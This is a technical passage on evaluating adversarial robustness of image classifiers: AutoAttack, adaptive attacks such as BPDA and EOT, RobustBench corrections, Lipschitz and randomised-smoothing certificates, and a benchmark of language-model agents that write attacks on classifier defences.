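PGD can mislead researchers even when they are only tuning a method. *ExGrad* (2026), a newer variant of adversarial training, changes how training uses the gradient from clean images and limits the change with a radius $R$. On one CIFAR-10 network, a radius of 0.8 improved on the baseline under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. At 1.0, accuracy under PGD was 2.47 points above the baseline, but accuracy fell under attacks that target particular wrong classes. At 1.2, accuracy under PGD reached 59.23%, while clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack fell further. Whether or not masking caused this discrepancy, anyone choosing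 the radius by PGD alone would have picked 1.2, the worst of the three settings under AutoAttack.

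## Standard attack suites and attacks adapted to the defence

PGD's results depend on its step size, loss function and starting points, and the best settings differ between defences. An evaluator who chooses them badly overstates the defence's accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein found that this happened even to researchers who tried to follow published guidelines, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning. They built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

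### Auto-PGD and its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and shortens them as the run goes on. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

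- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not shorten its steps at the last checkpoint, and it has found no higher loss since then.

After the attack halves its step size, it returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the first seven checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87 and 93 steps. The long first interval lets the attack explore the region before settling on one part of it. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can fall to 0.125/255.

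In the earlier one-input example, PGD with a fixed step of 0.02 alternated between 0.04 and 0.06 and never reached the peak at 0.05. If we ignore momentum, Auto-PGD would halve the step to 0.01 at the next checkpoint, go back to 0.04 and then reach the peak.

Croce and Hein tested 43 networks, and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of them. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD leaving 54.00% accuracy, compared with 54.84% for the fixed setting that most often did best.

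### A loss that rescaling cannot defeat

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. With the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, Auto-PGD left an average of 48.53%.

A simpler alternative to the cross-entropy is the margin loss, $-z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. But it grows and shrinks with the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. They therefore divide it by another gap between logits:

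$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest.

Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the defender multiplies all the logits by 10, the loss is −20/40, which is still −0.5. The original and rescaled networks have the same DLR loss on every image, so they have the same input gradient.

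The DLR loss helps greatly against Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Auto-PGD left the network with 79.67% accuracy when using the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% when using a targeted DLR loss. The division in the DLR loss only protects against rescaling, so a jagged loss surface can still stop the attack from making progress.

AutoAttack runs the DLR version separately against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. The targeted loss replaces $z_{(3)}$ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Otherwise, if the target were the third-highest class, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 with no gradient to follow.

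Targeting each class is slower, but outside MNIST it lowered measured accuracy on 35 of 36 networks. On the feature-scattering defence, accuracy fell from 48.96% with the untargeted DLR loss to 37.29% with the targeted one.

### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than maximising the loss within a budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point, and moves towards that approximate boundary. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so softmax saturation doesn't affect it. On Atzmon and colleagues' network it left 40.73% accuracy, slightly less than Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left.

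Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image and keeps the change if the network's output scores move in the attacker's favour. In AutoAttack, it runs once per image, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. The first three attacks take 100 steps per run, for a total of up to 1,900 gradient-based steps per image, plus the fourth attack's 5,000 queries. AutoAttack nearly matched the strongest published evaluation of LLR, which used 36,000 steps (180 restarts of 200 steps each).

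### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 defence papers without adjusting it for any of them. Of these, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. For all of the 49 except LLR, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. Some papers had used only part of the test set, but sampling error cannot explain differences of that size.

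The individual attacks often failed badly, as these results for five CIFAR-10 defences show:

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| JARN | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
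| CURE | 83.11% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.97% | 47.69% | 38.50% | 41.4% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |

The first defence changes the training loss, and k-winners-take-all is Xiao and colleagues' defence, discussed earlier under per-image worst cases. On Pang and colleagues' network, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy misses nearly every adversarial example, although other attacks fool the network on every image. The targeted DLR attack is the most reliable of the four. Across all 49 networks, accuracy under this attack was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

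Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack on all nine MNIST networks, although it looks weak in most of these rows. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 90.57%. This gap is a mild version of a standard warning sign for gradient masking, and it appears even in the most trusted defence.

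RobustBench ranks networks mainly by their AutoAttack scores. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, so it classified about a fifth of the test images correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The network comes from a 2024 paper, and no entry on the list is dated later, so newer defences may be missing.

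### Why a fixed suite is not an adaptive attack

A researcher designs an adaptive attack using knowledge of how a particular defence works. AutoAttack adjusts its step size during a run, but it uses the same four methods on every network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes a diverse set of attacks, evidence that they have converged, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack provides a diverse set of attacks and helps show that they have converged, but it cannot provide adaptive attacks.

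Researchers can also optimise against a fixed suite, even unintentionally. If they try ten variants of a defence and keep the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, they may have picked the variant on which its four attacks happen to work worst.

Two techniques appear in many adaptive attacks. The first, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), handles components with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the rounded value. A value of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a very small change doesn't alter that, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the value by 0.03, to 0.46, changes the rounded value to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.2.

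With BPDA, the attacker runs the image through the real defence, including the rounding, but replaces the rounding with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. For a component that only cleans up the image, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then 2, so the attack raises the value. The attacker uses the replacement only to search for an image, which must still fool the real defence to count as a success.

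The second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), handles randomness. If a classifier $f_r$ depends on random numbers $r$, each gradient is a noisy estimate, so the attacker averages several:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Suppose the average gradient for one colour value is 0.01 and the noise in a single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the noise is normally distributed, a single estimate has the wrong sign 31% of the time. The average of 20 estimates has the wrong sign about 1.3% of the time.

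Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested randomised defences. They left out FAB because it finds points so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. In all nine tests, accuracy under the modified suite was lower than the original papers reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

Athalye and colleagues relied largely on BPDA and EOT to break the seven ICLR 2018 defences that masked gradients, six of them completely and one partly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes these breaks as part of a persistent cycle that began when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

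The problem persists with diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's perturbation too. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes such a defence, cites three studies showing that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences because their gradients are masked. One of those studies found that PGD with EOT was a better test. The paper still uses AutoAttack to compare its method with adversarial training, for a fair comparison. But using the same attack on both defences favours one of them if the attack works much worse on it.

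### Scores that fell after AutoAttack

RobustBench lists the AutoAttack accuracy of each network alongside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For 83 of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, the two figures are the same. For another eleven, an attack that targets each wrong class lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five corrections are larger, and four of them exceed two points:

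| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack behind the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus examples transferred from the underlying network |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD, plus 30 restarts of Square Attack |

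SODEF adds a block to an adversarially trained network. The block simulates a differential equation and is meant to bring slightly different inputs to the same stable point. This makes SODEF a smoothness-based defence, though it is more complicated than a smoothness penalty. An attacker ran Auto-PGD on the underlying network, without the block, and then tested the full defence on the resulting images. It misclassified many of them, including images on which four attacks run directly on the full defence had failed.

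MeanSparse also modifies an adversarially trained network. When an internal value is close to its average, the method replaces it with the average. Small changes to the value then have no effect, and the gradient through that part of the network is zero. BPDA was built for this situation, and using it made both Auto-PGD attacks stronger.

After correction, SODEF and both MeanSparse entries score below the networks they modify. The network underlying SODEF has 66.56% robust accuracy on its own. SODEF seemed to add 4.7 points, but its corrected score is 2.4 points below the underlying network's. The networks underlying the two MeanSparse entries have 73.71% and 71.07%. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to improve on both, and one version's score of 75.28% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The higher-scoring version is now only 0.61 points below its underlying network, and a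 new attack might lower that network's score too, so the corrected scores remove the evidence of a benefit without proving that MeanSparse does harm.

The attack on k-winners-take-all needed no new technique. Square Attack is already part of AutoAttack, and much of the difference comes from running it 30 times instead of once, because a random search on a jagged loss surface gains a lot from extra attempts.

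The fifth correction is to MixedNUTS, which combines two classifiers and scored 70.08% under AutoAttack. Its original paper had already used an adaptive version of the suite and found 69.71%.

RobustBench also flags some AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable. It flags the results for SODEF and k-winners-take-all but not the two MeanSparse results, so an unflagged score can still be wrong by several points.

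The 83 unchanged entries do not show that AutoAttack is nearly always right. Most defences on the list are variants of adversarial training, on which gradient attacks work well. A score can also stay unchanged because no one has tried to lower it.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After Athalye and colleagues' results, adaptive testing became normal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers using it rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to check whether their adaptive tests were good enough.

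Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they tested, substantially reducing their accuracy, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Most of the defences were no more robust than a baseline network. The team contacted the developers of every defence, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and kept only one of any pair that seemed likely to fail in the same way, so the sample is not random. But they reported on every defence they initially selected. The result is therefore strong evidence that adaptive tests often fail, but it doesn't give the failure rate for defences in general.

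The original papers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, so it was just another fixed attack. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the defence might fail, tried the simplest attack that would test it, and revised the attack according to the result. Their successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only published techniques.

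They group the improvements into six themes. The most common, attacking the whole defence including any step that processes the image first, applied to seven of the thirteen defences. Concentrating on one or two components applied to six, as did using a different objective. One such objective is to find a perturbation that makes the model's internal values for the attacked image similar to those for an image from another class. This works well against defences that try to detect adversarial examples. No theme applied to more than seven defences, which supports the claim that no single attack would have broken them all.

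The attack on k-winners-take-all shows why the choice of search method matters. The defence replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 1 and the values are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, the output is (5.0, 0, 0). A small change to the image that raises the second value by 0.2 makes the output jump to (0, 5.1, 0). The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because the second value contributes nothing to the output there. The defence thus makes the network's response jagged, the opposite of what a smoothness penalty does. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training to 0.16%.

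Adversarial training did not make that version robust because its success depends on the attack used in training. If that attack often fails to find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A paper that adds a smoothness penalty to adversarial training therefore has to show that the combination is more robust than adversarial training alone under a strong attack.

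### An adaptive test for a smoothness-based defence

A smoothness penalty acts only during training, so at test time the attacker usually faces an ordinary differentiable network. There is less to adapt to than in a defence with extra components to remove or bypass, but the attacker still has to deal with the shape of the loss that the penalty produced.

The cross-entropy should not be the only loss in the test. A slope penalty can push a network towards large logits, which make the gradient vanish. Even a perfect search can also miss an adversarial example, because the cross-entropy can be highest at a point the network classifies correctly. Suppose an attack can reach two points within the budget. At the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and nine wrong classes have about 8% each, so the label is still correct although the loss is 1.20. At the second, the correct class has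 45% and one wrong class has 55%, which makes the label wrong with a loss of only 0.80.

Cross-entropy can be higher at a point the model still classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies, so an attack that maximises it can choose the first point and fail. The margin loss is negative at the first point and positive at the second, so maximising it favours the misclassified point. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that several of the thirteen defence evaluations they examined had used inconsistent losses. The margin loss or the DLR loss avoids the problem, especially when the attacker targets every wrong class in turn.

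The attacks should start from random points, because the penalty may have flattened the loss only at the image itself. Some runs should start from points chosen to produce varied logits, because such points revealed the label-smoothed network's weakness.

Some smoothness-based defences, such as SODEF, contain layers that are awkward to differentiate, and BPDA is the natural way to handle them. BPDA may also help with plain ReLU networks, whose gradients leave out units that are just about to switch on. An attacker can run the image through the real ReLU network and use GELU's slope only to compute the gradient, so that it includes those units. Whether this finds more adversarial examples depends on the network, but trying it takes little extra work.

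The test should also include adversarial examples made on a similar network. SODEF shows that this can work well when the defence modifies an already robust network, because the attacker can make the examples on the original. For a network trained with a smoothness penalty from the start, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture is probably a better source than an ordinary one, because perturbations that fool an ordinary network often have little effect on a robust one. The attacker can also use the transferred examples as starting points for a direct attack.

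A gradient-free attack then checks whether the gradients were useful. If Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attacks missed, this lowers the robust accuracy and suggests that the gradient attacks need more work. A single run of 5,000 queries may not be enough, as the result for k-winners-take-all shows. Square Attack left CURE with 47.69% accuracy when the gradient attacks left 38.50%, so a weaker result from a gradient-free attack doesn't prove that the measured robust accuracy is right.

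If one attack succeeds on many images where the others failed, the evaluator should find out why and improve that attack before publishing an accuracy figure.

### Whether adaptation can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. If they are right, the field depends on experts willing to spend days on each new paper. A standard suite needs no such expertise and produces comparable scores. AutoAttack, one such suite, improved on 48 of the 49 published evaluations it checked.

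Standard suites could have exposed some of the thirteen failures. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of two networks trained with Pang and colleagues' method, one of the thirteen, from a published 55.0% and 31.4% to 43.48% and 0.00% respectively. It also reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 52.4% to 18.50%, which was enough to refute the published claim but still overestimated the accuracy that remained.

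The thirteen successful attacks used only familiar tools, and a program can search through combinations of these, so there is also some room for automation. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes such a search. The program chooses a sequence of attacks with their parameters and loss functions, and may also transform the network into one that is easier to attack. A perturbation found on the transformed network counts only if it also fools the original. The search can reproduce many of an expert's steps, but only those that its designers included in the search space.

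AI agents are less restricted, because they can read the defence's code and write new attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do this. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for image-classifier defences with public code, and found 51 implementations from 46 papers that they could still run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which implement similar ideas in code written to be easy to analyse. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to produce perturbed versions within the usual budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images was less than half of its clean accuracy.

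The agent worked through four tasks in order. For the best model on the real code, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of defences that remained after each task was:

| Task | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

Most of the agent's failures happened before it had begun an attack. Some defences process the image with code that the agent could not convert, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. In one case, the agent handled a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient that was just the sum of the pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Fixing masked gradients is the main part of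 adapting an attack to a defence, so agents in early 2025 had automated some of the routine work but very little of the adaptation.

Results improved quickly. In the version presented that July at the machine-learning conference ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Much stronger coding models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

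The gap between 37% and 87% also suggests that messy code is a bigger obstacle than the defences themselves. A score of 100% is not the right target, because no attack can break a truly robust defence. The top network on RobustBench, for instance, keeps well over half of its clean accuracy under the best known attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn that some of the benchmark's implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one doesn't necessarily refute the original paper.

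Smoothness-based defences should be easier than average for such agents to attack. A network trained with CURE or LLR is usually differentiable already, so the agent can skip the step at which many attempts failed. The agent still has to choose losses, starting points and source networks, but much of that is a search through known options. Tramèr and colleagues' view still applies most strongly to defences that add unusual components.

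The early 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a research team could afford to run one on every new defence after AutoAttack and before an expert looks at it. If the agent succeeds, anyone can check the perturbed images without trusting the agent. If it fails, the team learns little about the defence, because even the best ensemble failed on 13% of exercises designed for students to break.

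## Guarantees from smoothness as a lower bound

However many attacks fail, accuracy under attack is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within the budget. Every image it counts is truly robust, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

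An image without a certificate may still be robust, because practical proof methods fail on some robust images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but it can withstand only small perturbations if its margins are small.

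The smoothness penalties described earlier give no such proof, because a certificate needs a limit on slope that holds wherever the attacker can go.

### The margin guarantee

Let $z(x)$ be the list of logits for image $x$. The logits are $L$-Lipschitz in L2 if, for every image and every perturbation,

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Here $L$ is a constant, the Lipschitz constant, rather than the loss. Let $m$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one. To close the margin as efficiently as possible, an attacker lowers the correct logit by some amount $a$, raises one wrong logit by $a$ and leaves the others alone. The margin then falls by $2a$, while the list of logits moves an L2 distance of $\sqrt{2}\,a$. A perturbation $\delta$ can move the logits by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, so it can reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$.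 The label therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $m = 1$ and $L = 1$, this radius is 0.71. A worst-case perturbation of that size lowers the correct logit by 0.5 and raises a wrong one by 0.5, producing a tie. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 10, so the rescaling that hides a cross-entropy gradient does not change the certified radius.

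A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if $L$ is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

### Keeping L small

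Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so researchers bound it layer by layer. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and ReLU's constant is 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If ten layers each stretch their input by a factor of at most 2, the bound is 1,024.

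The true constant is usually much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) calculated a bound for an ordinarily trained network that was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Together, their estimates imply a certified radius roughly 1/80 of the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation their attack found.

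To get useful certificates, researchers design networks for which the product of the layers' constants is nearly exact. Suppose a layer has singular values of 4 and 1. Dividing its weights by 4 reduces its constant to 1, but the layer then shrinks some signals to a quarter of their size. After several such layers, the margin may be tiny while the bound is still 1. An orthogonal weight matrix avoids this because it preserves the length of every input.

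Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- A penalty in the training loss pulls each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality by penalising $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$. The result is only close to orthogonal.
- A fixed formula converts freely adjustable parameters into weights that always satisfy the constraint. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$.
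- The optimiser moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so no training step breaks the constraint.

Training must also enlarge the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where $c$ is the desired radius. The correct logit is then still the largest only if the image has a certified radius above $c$.

Checking the Lipschitz condition at sampled points does not certify robustness. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalise violations at random points around the training images, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical and measure it with FGSM, PGD and a third attack.

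### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare Lipschitz-constrained networks on CIFAR-10. These are the results for training without extra data, with certified accuracy at three L2 radii:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
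| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

RobustBench lists an ordinary network at 94.78% clean accuracy, almost ten points higher than even the most accurate network here. The ranking also depends on the radius, as it does for attack-based scores. AOL is last at 36/255 and first at 108/255.

The constraint also limits the choice of architecture. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. More training data recovers some of the lost accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

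### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a certificate without constraining the network. They make many copies of the image, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, label every noisy copy with an ordinary base network, and return the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote, and the base network may be easy to fool on its own.

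Suppose the base network gives the top class with probability $p$ above one half. In the two-class case, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the value that 90% of draws fall below. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. The formula is also safe with more classes, since the runner-up's probability is at most $1 - p$.

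The proof asks how many votes a perturbation could cost. Perturbing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Of all the base networks that give the top class with probability $p$ at the original image, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, a shift of length $d$ leaves the top class with a share of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big).$$

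In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 leaves at least half. A radius larger than 0.64 cannot be proved from $p$ alone, because this worst-case network fails just beyond that distance.

Randomised smoothing also derives its guarantee from smoothness. Brau and colleagues note that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the smoothed probability of a class, is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, however sharply the base network's output changes.

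Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it. For CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to select the class and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on $p$ with 99.9% confidence. The classifier abstains if the bound is below 0.5. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.80 at the paper's $\sigma$ of 0.25.

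Hu and colleagues object that a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in security-critical uses. They add that each image requires thousands of network evaluations, which has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 using $\sigma = 0.25$, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best choice was $\sigma = 1$, which gave 12% certified and 44% clean accuracy. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that beyond a certain noise level, a network trained on noisy images may be unable to fit all its training data. They also found that smoothing is ineffective when the network is trained without noise.

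### Attacking the vote

Ordinary PGD on the base network is a poor test of a smoothed classifier. It finds one point that the base network mislabels, but the vote never uses that point alone. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of about 28, over 40 times the radius of 0.64, so it can easily mask the perturbation's effect. An attack on the vote count has no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes.

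Averaging the cross-entropy loss over many noisy copies seems the obvious fix, but Cohen and colleagues found attacks of this kind ineffective. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, explain that this is the wrong objective. Suppose there are two classes and ten noisy copies, and an attacker can choose between two perturbations:

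| Correct class's probability | Average loss | Loss of the average probability | Votes for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on nine copies, one in a million on the tenth | 1.48 | 0.21 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.4 on all ten copies | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 10 |

Maximising the average loss selects the perturbation in the top row, which fails. A single very confident mistake outweighs nine correct votes.

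SmoothAdv, the attack that Salman and colleagues propose, averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. With noise samples $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$, it uses PGD or a similar method to maximise

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big).$$

This selects the bottom row, which flips the vote. Salman and colleagues used up to 128 noise samples per gradient and found little benefit from more.

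Adversarial training with SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Adversarial training provides no proof by itself, but it produced base networks whose predictions were more consistent around each image, so the usual smoothing certificate gave larger radii. Standard adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

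### A tight bracket

For one CIFAR-10 network, the certified accuracy nearly equals the accuracy under attack. The network was trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range that each colour value can take within the attack budget and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the margin over every wrong class stays positive throughout its range, the image is certifiably robust. IBP therefore limits how far the outputs can move without using a Lipschitz constant.

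The intervals can be much too wide. If two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. CROWN-IBP therefore combines the intervals with a tighter linear bound, and trains the network to maximise the robustness that can be proved from its bounds.

At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, RobustBench lists the network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by 40 images in 10,000. Since no attack can reduce it below 32.24%, the network is provably more robust than the seven entries ranked below it, which all have at most 29.35% accuracy under attack. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

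*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the paper that introduced BRONet, lists similar brackets for other networks trained with interval bounds:

| Method | Budget | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
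| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% | 65.8% |

In the last row, the two measurements differ by 3.2 points. Better proofs might certify some of the images in that gap, and better attacks might succeed on others. Kaulen and colleagues use accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

If certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack, either the certificate or the evaluation is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe such a case in GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz-constrained networks. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the code had left uncertified. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the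 true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

### L2 certificates and L-infinity attacks

A bracket is valid only if both measurements use the same network, norm and budget. Many Lipschitz papers report certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, which looks larger than the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. But an L-infinity attacker who changes all 3,072 values by $\epsilon$ moves the image an L2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, about $55.4\,\epsilon$. A radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees protection only up to

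$$\frac{36/255}{55.4} \approx 0.65/255$$

in L-infinity, less than a tenth of the usual budget.

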